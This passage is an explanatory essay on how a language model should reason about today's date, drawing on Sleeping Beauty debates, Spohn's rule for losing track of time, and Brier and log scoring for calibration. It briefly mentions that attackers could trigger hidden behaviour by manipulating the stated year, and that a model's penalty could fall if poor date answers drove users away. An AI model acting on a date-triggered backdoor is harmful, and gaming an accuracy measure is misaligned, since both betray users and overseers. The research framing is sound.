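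Other dates are false on purpose. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses prompts with an artificial cutoff date, and an answer counts as wrong if it relies on later events. Users also set stories in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues warn of a more serious risk, that attackers could trigger hidden behaviour in a model by manipulating the current year.

Developers also have reasons to want models that resist false statements. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts facts about the real world, such as by claiming that crabs are fictional. A model can be sceptical of that claim and still accept real news, because real news contradicts the training text only about things that change. A later date would lead one to expect a new president or a new version of a product, but it could not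 make it true that crabs have never existed.

Most accidental errors make the stated date too early, because outdated prompts and replayed conversations contain dates that have already passed. Suppose 95 percent of all runs whose system prompt states March 2027 take place in that month, 4 percent later and 1 percent earlier. The model should be 95 percent confident that it is March 2027, and 99 percent confident that it is March 2027 or later. A stated date from before the training cutoff cannot be the present date, although the user may still want an answer written as if it were.

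The same approach works when two dates conflict. Suppose the system prompt gives the date as June 2026, but the user pastes a log with entries from September 2026. If 4 percent of system prompts are out of date and 1 log in 1,000 comes from a machine whose clock runs months ahead, an outdated prompt is about 40 times as likely as a wrong log, other things being equal. The model should assign a probability of about 98 percent to the date being September or later.

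## How the belief should change between training and use, and during a conversation

People rarely work out the date from scratch. Someone who goes to bed knowing it is Thursday wakes up believing it is Friday, without looking at a calendar. A language model has no such recent knowledge, because its training text ends months before its first conversation with a user. Users also sometimes return to a conversation weeks after they began it. We therefore need a rule for how beliefs about the present should change as time passes, and to know whether a model has any earlier belief the rule could apply to.

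### Why ordinary conditioning fails for "now"

Ordinary conditioning only rules possibilities out, so whatever is certain stays certain. This is reasonable for a claim like "It rained on March 4, 2027", which never stops being true, but not for "It is 9:00". In an example from Meacham, a person watching an accurate clock is certain that it is 9:00. If she updated only by conditioning, she would have to stay certain of it when the clock showed 9:01.

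The change does not even require evidence. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, points out that a person could close her eyes, stop her ears and still come to believe, rationally, that it is later than before. He credits this to an inner sense of time and proposes a rule for it. Let P(t) be her earlier credence that it was then time t, and p(z) her later credence that z units of time have passed since. Her later credence that it is time t′ is

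P′(t′) = Σ P(t) × p(z),

where the sum covers every pair of t and z that add up to t′. Suppose she thought it equally likely to be June 6 or June 7, and now thinks it equally likely that one or two days have passed. Her credences should be 25 percent for June 7, 50 percent for June 8 and 25 percent for June 9. Her credences about lasting facts, such as whether it rained on June 6, stay the same.

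Under Spohn's proposal, she makes this shift first and then conditions on any new evidence. If she reversed the order, she would look at a clock and then add back the uncertainty it had just removed.

Spohn's only requirement for p(z) is that z is not negative, because a poor sense of time is no more irrational than poor eyesight. A model has no inner sense of time, so it would have to base p(z) on what it knows about deployment. In the earlier traffic example, the average run took place 14.6 months after the training cutoff, so a p(z) that matched the traffic would have that mean. A model that always answers with its cutoff year is behaving as if almost no time had passed.

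### Reflection

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the principle of Reflection in 1984. It requires your present credence in a claim, conditional on your later having credence x in it, to be x. If you know that tomorrow you will be 80 percent confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 80 percent confident today. This is because your later self normally has all your present evidence and more. If you don't know what your later credence will be, your present credence should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely you think each is.

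The principle has well-known exceptions, such as when your later self will be drunk or will have forgotten something. It also needs adjusting for beliefs about what day it is. If you know that tomorrow you will be certain that it is Friday, that is no reason to believe that today is Friday. Spohn shifts the content of the belief, so that you should now be certain that *tomorrow* is Friday.

Even the adjusted principle fails for people who lose track of time. Someone who knows it is noon and expects to be unsure of the time by evening has no reason to be unsure at noon. Spohn concludes that losing track of time is more like forgetting than learning.

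Thirders also violate Reflection. On Sunday, their Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in Heads, although she knows that it will be 1/3 when she wakes on Monday. Weatherson (2011) replies in *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty* that some violation is unavoidable. In his argument, Beauty wakes on Wednesday and learns that the experiment is over. She can then rule out that her last waking was on Monday after Tails, because after Tails she also woke on Tuesday. If her credence in Heads was 1/2 during that last waking and is still 1/2 on Wednesday, ordinary conditioning implies that she had given no credence to Monday-and-Tails, which is absurd.

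A thirder's credence in Heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2 on Wednesday, returning to its Sunday value. For a halfer who follows Lewis, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Double halfers can keep it at 1/2 throughout, but only because they reject ordinary conditioning in such cases.

### The Prisoner

In 2003, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which losing track of time seems to change a belief about an ordinary fact. In Spohn's version, a dictator jails you at 6 p.m. and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to free you within a day or hold you for three years. You have no watch. The light in your cell will go off a minute before midnight if you will be held, and stay on if you will be freed.

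At 6 p.m., your credence that you will go free is 1/2. At 11 p.m. the light is still on, as it would be whether or not you will go free, but you are no longer sure of the time. Spohn supposes that your sense of time gives you the credences in the first row below.

| | 9 p.m. | 10 p.m. | 11 p.m. | Midnight | 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of time alone | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Chance that the light is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
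| After seeing that the light is on | 2/15 | 4/15 | 6/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |

Seeing the light on raises your credence that midnight has not yet come from 67 to 80 percent. It also raises your credence in freedom to 12/15 × 1/2 + 3/15 × 1, or 60 percent, because midnight may have passed without the light going off. If the light is still on at 1 a.m., your credence in freedom rises to about 86 percent on Spohn's figures.

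This is puzzling because you knew at 6 p.m. that the light would be on at 11 p.m. whichever way the coin landed. Arntzenius concludes that a change in purely self-locating belief can alter a rational person's credence about the coin.

Bradley denies this and argues that the prisoner does learn something about the world. He defends the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, a name he takes from Michael Titelbaum. In his version, gaining or losing only self-locating beliefs that one was not uncertain about should never change a credence about what the world is like. In apparent exceptions, the person can also be learning something ordinary about the world. For example, a soldier who looks at his watch and sees that it is noon, when an enemy barrage was due to end, also learns that he has survived the barrage.

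Bradley's claim is easier to accept if we describe the prisoner's evidence by how the night feels to him. At some moment, it will seem to him that about five hours have passed. Suppose the first row of the table gives the chances that this moment comes at each hour. At 6 p.m., he can't be sure that the light will be on at that moment, because the moment might come after midnight. The chance that the light will be on is 5/6. If it is on, his credence in freedom will be 3/5, and if it is off, his credence will be 0. The average, weighted by these chances, is 5/6 × 3/5, or 1/2, as Reflection requires.

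The violation appears only when we identify the prisoner's later credence by clock time, as the one he will have at 11 p.m., and he can't identify it that way once he has lost track of time. This supports the view in the forum post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* that the Prisoner and Arntzenius's similar puzzles don't require us to depart from conditioning on evidence.

A model that receives an undated question is in much the same position. Suppose again that its developer will keep it in service for either 12 months or 36, with equal probability, and that questions arrive at a steady rate. Before accounting for the question, the model gives each of the 36 months equal credence. The question then provides the same kind of evidence as the light, because it shows that the model is still in service. The model was certain to be in service during the first 12 months and had a 1/2 chance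 of being in service afterwards. Conditioning on the question therefore raises the credence in the longer deployment from 1/2 to 3/4, the thirder's figure. This update depends on not knowing the month. An employee with a calendar would learn nothing about the length of service from a question in month 11, since the model would be in service then either way.

A halfer could object that the model has no credences when nobody is using it, so it never spread them over 36 months. Spohn faces a similar objection, that a sleeper has no credences, because he assigns Beauty equal credences in Monday and Tuesday just before she wakes. He then calculates that she has a 3/4 probability of being awake and that, once she is awake, Heads has a probability of 1/3. He answers the objection by saying that people keep their beliefs as dispositions while they sleep. A model's stored weights also preserve its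 dispositions between runs. Including the months after retirement is stranger, because the model may have no users then.

### A conversation resumed weeks later

Suppose a user starts a conversation on March 3, 2027, and the system prompt gives that date. The user leaves the page open and writes again on March 24. If the software updates the date whenever it sends the conversation to the model, the model sees the correct date. If the software keeps the original date, the model still sees "March 3" and may not be able to tell whether ten minutes or three weeks have passed.

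Unlike Beauty, who loses her memory of Monday, the model in this conversation has a complete record of what was said and lacks only the times. One of its earlier replies may include the statement that today is March 3. That was true when the model wrote it, but the model should now take the statement to mean that it wrote that reply on March 3.

*The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum, 2008) gives a general method for this kind of translation. Titelbaum's framework allows ordinary conditioning between two times only if nothing that was certain at the earlier time has become uncertain. Claims about "now" often break this condition, so he replaces them with claims whose truth does not change. The replacement is legitimate if, at each time, the person is certain that the old and new claims are either both true or both false.

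In his example, Olga wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m.", so she knows that it reset during the night and may be a few hours off. She goes back to sleep and wakes again when it shows 2 p.m. To work out how confident she should be that it is now afternoon, she can replace "now" with "the second time I wake". Her confidence should equal the credence she had when she first woke that her second waking would be in the afternoon, given that the clock would then show 2 p.m.

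A conversation supplies similar descriptions, such as "the time of the user's tenth reply". When the model reads that reply, its credence that it is April should equal the credence, based on the start of the conversation, that a tenth reply with this content would arrive in April. To estimate this, it needs to know how long users usually wait before replying. Suppose 3 percent of replies come more than a week after the previous message, and the gaps are independent. The chance of at least one such gap is 3 percent by the first reply and 26 percent by the tenth. The stated date therefore becomes less reliable as the conversation gets longer, even if nothing in it suggests a delay.

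After the model allows for the time that may have passed, it can use the content of a reply to correct its estimate, which is the order Spohn recommends. Suppose a user mentioned on March 3 that she would fly on March 20, and her next message complains that the flight was late. A model that was still certain it was March 3 would have to treat the complaint as a slip or a joke. A model that first allowed for a gap might give a 3 percent credence to the date being March 20 or later. Suppose also that one in ten users who return after their flight would write such a message, compared with one in 10,000 who return before it. The message then raises the model's credence that the flight has taken place to about 97 percent.

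Titelbaum's method needs a description that picks out the present and no other time, and some resumed conversations don't provide one. The user might come back after three weeks and ask for a new answer to her last message, so the software sends the model the same text again. "The time of the tenth reply" still picks out one moment, but that moment may no longer be the present. Because the text is the same, the model gives each possible answer the same probability in both runs. If 5 percent of runs on such text are repeats from a later day, the best it can do is assign a 5 percent probability to a later day both times.

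Beauty lacks a unique description too, since neither "Monday" nor "the second waking" is certain to pick out the present. Titelbaum avoids this problem by supposing that the researchers later tell her it is Monday. She can then use "Monday" for the present day, and her credence in Heads should be what it was on Sunday. Learning the day must have raised that credence, because it ruled out a possibility in which the coin landed Tails. Her credence on waking was therefore below 1/2. The argument does not use a principle of indifference, so it does not establish the exact figure of 1/3. It also makes Beauty a counterexample to the thesis Bradley defends.

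### What stands in for Sunday

Both sides of the Sleeping Beauty dispute compare Beauty's credences on waking with those she had on Sunday, when she knew the date and the rules of the experiment. A model's closest equivalent to Sunday might be its state at the end of training. Its weights stay as they were then, much as the drug returns Beauty to her earlier beliefs. If that state counts as an earlier self with a credence of 1/2 in a long deployment, the model would need a reason to depart from that credence in later runs. Lewis's argument for 1/2 depends on such a comparison, since he holds that only new evidence can change a credence. Spohn rejects that principle even for Beauty. He argues that losing track of time isn't a response to evidence, but that a rational person must still adjust her other beliefs to it.

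If the developer asked the finished model "What year is it?" on the last day of training, it would give each answer the same probability as it gives a user a year later, because the weights and the context are the same. Later runs therefore have no different, earlier credence about the date to inherit or revise. Any allowance for the time between training and use must already be in the weights when training ends.

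The alternative is that there is no earlier self, and each run forms its credences afresh from a fixed prior and the context. Meacham gives a similar account of people's beliefs, in which a person's present credences depend on her present evidence and on "hypothetical priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. These priors never change. She can again give credence to a possibility she once ruled out if her evidence no longer excludes it.

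This fits a model better than it fits a person. The weights serve as the priors, and the context is the present evidence. Unlike Meacham's priors, which reflect no evidence, the weights already reflect the training text. We should therefore judge a model's prior by whether it is reasonable for a system that was trained on text ending in January and is now in use. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tend to name a year close to the end of their training data. By that standard, these models have a poor prior, even if the year they name was right when training ended.

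A language model has no equivalent of Sleeping Beauty's Sunday, so Lewis can't argue that its credences should stay where they were. But this does not establish the thirder's answer, since Meacham uses hypothetical priors to support double halfing. The dispute is then about the prior, and in particular whether a deployment history should get more credence because it contains more runs.

Starting from the same priors each time can also let beliefs shift without good reason. Suppose the person watching the clock considers two possible worlds equally likely at 9:00. Meacham notes that if she simply conditions her priors over centred worlds, she could become 90 percent confident of one of them at 9:01, although she has learned only the time. Similarly, changing the date in a prompt from March 3 to March 4 should hardly affect a model's opinion about the cause of a software bug. A model doesn't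 keep its beliefs from one day to the next as a person does, so its training has to produce this stability.

Meacham's own rule, compartmentalised conditioning, provides most of this stability because it sets the credences in possible worlds before dividing them among positions. He illustrates a drawback of the rule with coloured rooms. After Tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday. After Heads, a second coin decides the colour of her room on Monday. When she opens her eyes and sees black, she rules out half of the Heads worlds but none of the Tails worlds, so her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing white would have had the same effect, so she could have predicted the fall before opening her eyes, which is another failure of Reflection.

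Meacham thinks this matters little for people, because they seldom have reason to believe that someone else's experiences match their own. That defence is weak for language models, which constantly receive prompts that are identical or differ only trivially. His rule behaves here like Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, so a random request number in the prompt would again raise the model's credence that the deployment is long.

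### Stalnaker and thoughts about "this run"

In Robert Stalnaker's approach, as Weatherson explains it, Beauty can't think on Sunday about the particular waking that she will later call "this one". Once awake, she can ask whether *this* waking is on Monday, and the answer is an ordinary fact that never changes. She divides her credence among the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday, then rules out Heads-and-Tuesday by ordinary conditioning. If the four combinations started out equal, her credence in Heads becomes 1/3.

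This also explains why Reflection fails for her. Weatherson cites an analysis by the philosopher Ray Briggs, according to which Reflection is guaranteed only for people who know what their evidence is. Beauty can't know on Sunday that she lacks evidence about this waking, because she can't yet think about this waking.

The description fits a model, because nothing in its training text could single out a particular future run. If a model could think about "this run" and started with equal credences in the three years of each possible deployment, the calculation would be the same as in the archived-copy example, and the long deployment would get a credence of 3/4.

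This argument depends on the equal starting credences, which Weatherson doubts for much the same reasons he doubts Elga's indifference principle. Beauty might instead give Heads-and-Tuesday no credence from the start, because she already knows that she would be asleep then. Ruling it out would then change nothing, and Heads would stay at 1/2. Stalnaker's approach lets Beauty take the final step by ordinary conditioning, but halfers and thirders can still disagree about the credences she should start with.

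Weatherson prefers a different argument for 1/3. His argument about Wednesday shows that Heads-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday deserve equal credence. To compare Heads-and-Monday with Tails-and-Monday, he imagines a time traveller who visits Beauty on Sunday, shows her a video of herself waking, and tells her that the waking is on Monday. Her credence in Heads remains 1/2. She forgets the visit overnight, so when she wakes she has lost only the information that this waking is on Monday. Weatherson treats this loss as conditioning in reverse, so her credence in Heads given that it is Monday must still be 1/2. The two Monday possibilities therefore deserve equal credence.

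A developer can do something similar without a time traveller by deleting the date from a prompt and running the model again. Suppose the model gives the long deployment a credence of 1/2 when the prompt includes a date in the first year of service. By Weatherson's reasoning, without the date the model should still give it 1/2 on the assumption that this is the first year. If the three years of the long deployment also deserve equal credence, the total credence in the long deployment is again 3/4.

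The dated and undated runs are separate, so no run loses any information. If each run starts from a fixed prior, Weatherson's rule about forgetting becomes a requirement that adding a date to a prompt have the same effect as conditioning on that date. Bostrom would reject this requirement because, on his view, a run with a dated prompt is not among the runs that an undated run might be. He would then have to explain why the same weights should use one prior for dated prompts and another for undated ones.

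## What it means for credences over the date to be calibrated

A developer can train a model towards better starting credences about the date, but first needs a way to tell which are better. One test is calibration, which has to be checked over many runs. For example, among all the runs in which a model gives 2027 a probability of 60 percent, the year should be 2027 in about 60 percent. When the prompt is only "What year is it?", the model gives the same forecast in every run, so it is calibrated exactly when its probability for each year equals the share of those runs that take place in that year.

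Suppose that 10 percent of a model's runs fall in the cutoff year and 60, 25 and 5 percent in the three years after it. A calibrated model gives the four years the same probabilities, so it assigns the correct year only 10 percent when it runs in the cutoff year and only 5 percent when it runs in the last year. No forecast without dated evidence can avoid this, because raising the probability of one year lowers that of another. The model can be calibrated only on average over its runs, and that average depends on which runs the tester includes. A tester who asks once a day gives quiet months as much weight as busy ones, so credences weighted by calendar time would pass that test, while credences weighted by number of runs would usually fail it.

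### Scoring rules

Calibration does not show how well a model uses its evidence. Suppose half of the runs in every year include a correct date. One model ignores the date and always gives the four years 10, 60, 25 and 5 percent. The other is certain of the year when the date is given, and otherwise gives the same four percentages. Both are calibrated over all the runs, but the second is far more useful.

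A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. The best known is the Brier score, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. For a forecast of the year, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each year and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true year and 0 for the others. The penalty is 0 for certainty in the true year and 2 for certainty in a wrong one.

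In the four-year example, a model that is certain of the cutoff year is wrong in 90 percent of runs, so its mean penalty is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. Certainty in the next year is wrong in 40 percent of runs and has a mean penalty of 0.8. A model that gives the run distribution has a different penalty in each year. In the year after the cutoff, it is

(0 − 0.1)² + (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.05)² = 0.235.

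In the other three years the penalty is 1.235, 0.935 and 1.335, so the mean over all runs is

0.1 × 1.235 + 0.6 × 0.235 + 0.25 × 0.935 + 0.05 × 1.335 = 0.565.

If half of the runs state the date, the model that reads it has a mean penalty of about 0.28, while the model that ignores it stays at 0.565.

For the bare question, no forecast does better than 0.565. If a share pᵢ of the runs falls in year i, and the model gives that year a probability of qᵢ, the mean penalty is

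1 − Σ pᵢ² + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)².

The model cannot change the first two terms, which come to 0.565 here. The last sum is zero only if every probability matches the share of runs, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by issuing the distribution they believe.

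Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Adding up the plain differences without squaring them gives the run distribution a mean penalty of 1.13 and certainty in the next year a mean penalty of 0.8, so the rule rewards a model for overstating its confidence. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, reject this linear rule because it favours credences of 0 or 1 unless someone starts at exactly 1/2.

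The logarithmic score, or log score, is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the true year. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score.

| Forecast | Mean Brier penalty | Mean log penalty |
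|---|---|---|
| Certainty in the cutoff year | 1.8 | Infinite |
| 97% for the cutoff year, 1% for each other year | 1.73 | 4.15 |
| Certainty in the next year | 0.8 | Infinite |
| 97% for the next year, 1% for each other year | 0.77 | 1.86 |
| 25% for each year | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| The run distribution | 0.565 | 1.03 |

Even certainty in the most common year does worse than an even spread over all four. A model that is certain of the cutoff year gives the true year zero probability in 90 percent of runs, so its mean log penalty is infinite, because −ln q grows without limit as q approaches zero. In practice, a language model seldom gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. But each time a model that is nearly certain of the cutoff year divides its probabilities for the later years by ten, its mean log penalty rises by about 2.1, whereas its mean Brier penalty never rises above 1.8.

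The log score's severe penalty for giving the true year a very low credence is appropriate, because a model may later have to correct its estimate. If it starts with a credence of 1 percent in the true year, it needs evidence 99 times as likely in that year as in the others to reach even odds. If it starts with 0.01 percent, it needs evidence about 10,000 times as likely. No evidence can raise a credence of zero. The log score gives these three credences clearly different penalties, while the Brier score penalizes them almost equally.

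### Total and average inaccuracy

In the four-year example, we know the shares of runs. When the length of deployment is uncertain, we must also decide how much weight to give a history with many runs relative to one with few. Kierland and Monton studied this choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem by looking for the credence in Heads that minimises Beauty's expected Brier penalty, scoring only that credence.

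Call that credence h. If the coin lands Heads, she wakes once, with a penalty of (1 − h)². If it lands Tails, she wakes twice, with a penalty of h² each time. One option is to add up the penalties within each outcome, which gives an expected total of

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h².

The derivative of this expression is 3h − 1, so the minimum is at h = 1/3. The expected total is 1/3 there, compared with 3/8 at h = 1/2.

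The other option is to average the penalties within each outcome. The two Tails wakings then count as much as one, and the expected average is

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h².

The derivative is now 2h − 1, so the minimum is at h = 1/2, where the expected average is 1/4, compared with 5/18 at h = 1/3. Minimising the total therefore gives the thirder's answer, and minimising the average gives the halfer's. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends both results to every strictly proper scoring rule, including the log score.

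The same calculation works for Short and Long, the equally likely deployments of 12 and 36 months with equal monthly traffic. Let e be the model's credence that an undated run is early, meaning in the first 12 months, and count each year's runs as one unit. Short has one unit of early runs. Long has one unit of early runs and two of later ones. The expected total is

1/2 × (1 − e)² + 1/2 × [(1 − e)² + 2e²] = (1 − e)² + e²,

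which is lowest at e = 1/2. For the expected average, one divides the penalties in Long by its three units:

1/2 × (1 − e)² + 1/2 × [(1 − e)² + 2e²] / 3 = 2/3 × (1 − e)² + 1/3 × e².

This is lowest at e = 2/3. The two answers match those from SIA and SSA. The same method gives Long a credence of 3/4 using the total and 1/2 using the average.

### Whether to add or to average

Kierland and Monton offer a reason for each goal. Beauty might want all her opinions to be accurate, and after Tails she has two, one at each waking. Or she might care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the wakings this might be. Kierland and Monton find neither reason conclusive and consider both goals permissible.

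The averaging calculation in the second reason favours 1/2 because it gives Heads and Tails equal weight, but whether Beauty should still do that after waking is the point in dispute. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, people always expect their own credence to be the most accurate. In the example from *Accuracy and Calibration*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, someone with a credence of 70 percent expects any other figure to do worse. So once Beauty is awake, she expects 1/3 to be the most accurate credence in Heads if she is a thirder, and 1/2 if she is a halfer.

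The calculation is more useful when done in advance, while everyone agrees that Heads has probability 1/2. A developer is in that position before release. Each run may serve a different user, and a wrong date harms that user however many others also receive one, so the developer has good reason to minimise the total.

In Kierland and Monton's Duplicating Beauty case, God creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate planet if a coin lands Tails. They think Beauty should minimise average inaccuracy, because she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate for someone else's sake. But suppose she and any duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason on Sunday to choose a credence of 1/3 in Heads for the next day. The developer has the same kind of reason, because the model's errors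 harm other people.

Builes argues in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that what someone should believe at a given time should not depend on facts about personal identity, such as whether Beauty's second waking belongs to the same person. If Beauty minimises only her own total penalty, her credence should be 1/3 in the original problem and 1/2 in Duplicating Beauty, even though the two cases have the same structure. Minimising her average penalty gives 1/2 in both, so Builes prefers it. His point about identity matters more for language models, because philosophers disagree about whether two runs belong to one subject. However, a developer who adds up the penalties of all runs, whoever they belong to, also gets the same credence in both cases, 1/3.

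In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) defends averaging from Beauty's point of view on Sunday. In his example, a machine will scan and destroy Fred tonight, then recreate him on a moon. If a fair coin lands Tails, the machine will also create a second copy on another moon. Minimising total inaccuracy would give every copy a credence of 2/3 in Tails. Fred would know this tonight while his own credence in Tails was 1/2, which violates Reflection. Schwarz thinks that an ideally rational person who knows he is ideally rational would never disagree with his successors in this way.

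He also argues that totals lead to odd preferences about how many believers there should be. If accuracy scores are positive, a large crowd with poor beliefs can have a better total than one person with excellent beliefs. If the scores are penalties, one person with poor beliefs can have a better total than a large crowd with excellent ones. This could affect a model whose answers influence how much people use it, since its total penalty would fall if it were so bad at dates that most users left. A developer can prevent this by choosing a fixed set of runs in advance and comparing forecasts on that set.

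Schwarz nevertheless accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3. In his view, the best policy for changing her beliefs after Sunday conflicts with the rule that beliefs should fit one's present evidence, and this conflict may explain some of the long disagreement over the problem.

Ackermans shows that the averaging policy has a strange consequence. Suppose that if the coin lands Tails, Beauty wakes on a million days and learns the date at once on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. On the dated days, she can be certain of Tails and has no penalty. Because her penalty is averaged over all million days, her two undated Tails wakings get almost no weight, and her best credence in Heads on an undated waking is 0.999998.

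Dated runs would distort a model's estimate in the same way. If Long contained another 97 units of runs with a stated date and Short contained none, averaging over all runs would make the model 98 percent confident that an undated run was early. Ackermans fixes the policy by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which returns her credence to 1/2 and the model's to 2/3. But he adds that on Sunday Beauty has no clear reason to divide by the number of wakings, since she will really have a belief at each one. The same applies to a developer planning for future runs, which is a reason to use the total rather than the average.

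### Bradley's objection to minimising inaccuracy

Bradley accepts both of Kierland and Monton's calculations but denies that they give Beauty a reason to believe anything. Suppose someone will score your opinion about a fair coin twice if it lands Tails and once if it lands Heads. You could reduce your expected total penalty by leaning towards Tails, even though you have no evidence for Tails. The Brier score is no longer proper under this arrangement. Bradley argues that Beauty makes the same mistake if she minimises her total inaccuracy.

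Averaging removes the double counting, but Bradley thinks the goal of minimizing inaccuracy is at fault. In his example, a demon will give you many true beliefs if you believe for one day that the moon is made of cheese, and will otherwise ruin your reasoning for life. Believing it would greatly reduce your inaccuracy, but you would still have no evidence for it. He then changes the case so that all the beliefs occur at a single moment. Minimizing total inaccuracy and minimizing average inaccuracy now require the same thing, which is still to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

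Something similar could happen with dates if users reply with the correct date when a model gives an absurd answer, such as 1950, but say nothing when it gives a plausible wrong year. A model that always began with 1950 might then have a lower penalty over whole conversations than a model with sensible credences. A tester can remove this incentive by scoring each answer separately, on contexts that the model's earlier answers did not influence.

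The double-counting objection is less convincing for dates than for the coin. Both scores after Tails concern the same toss, whereas each additional run in Long has its own date, which a user may need to know. If the deployment history is known, counting every run gives the frequencies that a calibrated forecast should match. The objection is stronger against the credence in Long itself, because the scores from all of Long's runs concern the same decision by the developer. A low total penalty gives a developer a reason to prefer a credence of 3/4, but it does not show that the evidence supports 3/4.

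### Checking calibration on logged runs

If a developer logs the context and time of each run, a tester can later give an archived copy of the model the same contexts and ask it to forecast the date. The tester has to hide the date of the test from the model, for instance by turning off web search and reusing the system prompt unchanged.

A simple check of calibration uses 90 percent intervals. In each run, the model gives two dates, assigning a 5 percent chance that the present is before the first and a 5 percent chance that it is after the second. If the model is calibrated, the true date falls within the interval in about 90 percent of runs. The percentage of runs in which it does is called coverage.

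A model should give the same interval every time it is asked the bare question. In the earlier example of a 24-month deployment whose traffic peaks in months 7 to 12, that interval should run from 1.5 to 21 months after release. A tester who checks the logs after three months will find that the interval contained the true date in only 50 percent of runs. After a year the figure will be 94 percent, and in the last three months of service no new run will fall inside the interval. The intended 90 percent applies only to the complete deployment, so none of these results is a fault in the forecast.

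The tester should also group runs by type of context, such as bare questions, prompts with a stated date, pasted logs with timestamps, prompts that mention unfamiliar products, and late replies in long conversations. Otherwise, opposite errors can cancel out. If coverage is 100 percent in the half of runs with a stated date and 80 percent in the half without one, overall coverage is 90 percent, exactly the target.

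The tester must group runs using only what the model can read. If the tester groups undated runs by their true year, only a forecast that is certain of that year passes, and no single forecast can pass for more than one year. Pooling the probabilities for different years makes the test too lenient. A model that gives four possible years 25 percent each always passes, because exactly one of the four is the true year.

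Useless intervals can also have the right coverage. A model that named a whole century in nine runs out of ten and a day in the distant past in the tenth would have exactly 90 percent coverage. The tester should therefore also report the mean Brier or log penalty for each group. These penalties require probabilities, so an answer that names one year, like the near-cutoff years that van Adrichem and colleagues recorded, is not enough.

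### Why a million runs are not a million tests

A million logged runs of one model show precisely how its traffic was spread over time. They can also show how well the model reads timestamps and product names, because different users supply different material. But they provide only one observation of how long a deployment lasts, because they all come from the same deployment.

Suppose a model gives Long a credence of 75 percent in each of a million undated runs, and the developer keeps the model in service for 36 months. Long is then true in every run. This is not surprising, because a single decision by the developer made Long true in all million runs at once, and the model gave that outcome a probability of 75 percent. If the runs had been independent tests, a calibrated credence of 75 percent would normally have matched the observed frequency to within about a tenth of a percentage point,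 and a frequency of 100 percent would have been overwhelming evidence that the credence was too low.

Testing forecasts of how long a model will be deployed requires data on many deployments. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding when models' training data ends, includes a table that could serve as a starting point. It lists release dates and developers' stated cutoffs, which are six or seven months apart for Claude 3 Opus and about four months apart for Claude Sonnet 4. These records need checking, since the table gives two stated cutoffs for Jamba Large 1.7, one of which is later than its listed release date. A tester would also need each model's retirement date and traffic, which usually only its developer has in full.

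A tester who combines results from several models must also choose between totals and averages. Suppose again that half of the models stay in service for 12 months and half for 36, with equal monthly traffic. Half of all runs are early, so a tester who pools the runs will find a forecast of 1/2 calibrated. If the tester instead calculates the share of early runs for each model, it is 100 percent for the models with 12 months of service and 33 percent for the others. The average of these shares is 67 percent, which favours a forecast of 2/3.

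*Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* finds the same difference when researchers repeat Beauty's experiment. Averaging the penalties within each experiment first keeps the best credence in Heads at 1/2, while averaging over all wakings together moves it towards 1/3 as the number of experiments grows, as in Bostrom's hybrid model.

Pooling the runs is better for a developer who wants to know how often users receive a good estimate. The margin of error should still reflect the number of models. One way to calculate it is to randomly sample models, keeping all of each model's runs together, and see how much the result varies. Sampling single runs instead could make the result look far more certain than it is if one model is very popular. Models are also not fully independent if one company or law determines when several of them retire.

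The tester will also underestimate how long deployments last if they leave out models that are still in service. Suppose the tester looks at 100 models released two years ago, half of them Short and half Long. The developer has retired all of the Short models and none of the Long ones, so a tester who studied only retired models would conclude that every deployment lasts 12 months. The tester can avoid this error by using only models released at least 36 months ago, but few language models in wide use are that old. The tester can instead include the unfinished deployments and record only that each has lasted at least 24 months.

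## What tested models believe about the date

When a user asks what year it is, a language model usually names a single year instead of giving a probability for each possible date, so researchers have to decide what to treat as the model's credence.

### What counts as a credence

The simplest way to measure a model's belief about the date is to ask it. It can answer "2026", or give a percentage for each year if asked. But the model generates these percentages as text, and they may not match how it handles dates in other tasks.

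A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can use those instead. If a model gives "2023" a probability of 60 percent after the words "Today, the year is", that resembles a credence of 60 percent that the year is 2023. But the other 40 percent reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the date, since the sentence could also continue with "almost over".

One can also infer the date a model assumes from its behaviour. A model that writes "In 2027 there will be an election" treats 2027 as the future, whatever date it would give if asked. Few requests ask for the date, so a model's implicit beliefs probably affect more of its work than the year it states.

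### Verb tense and the direct question

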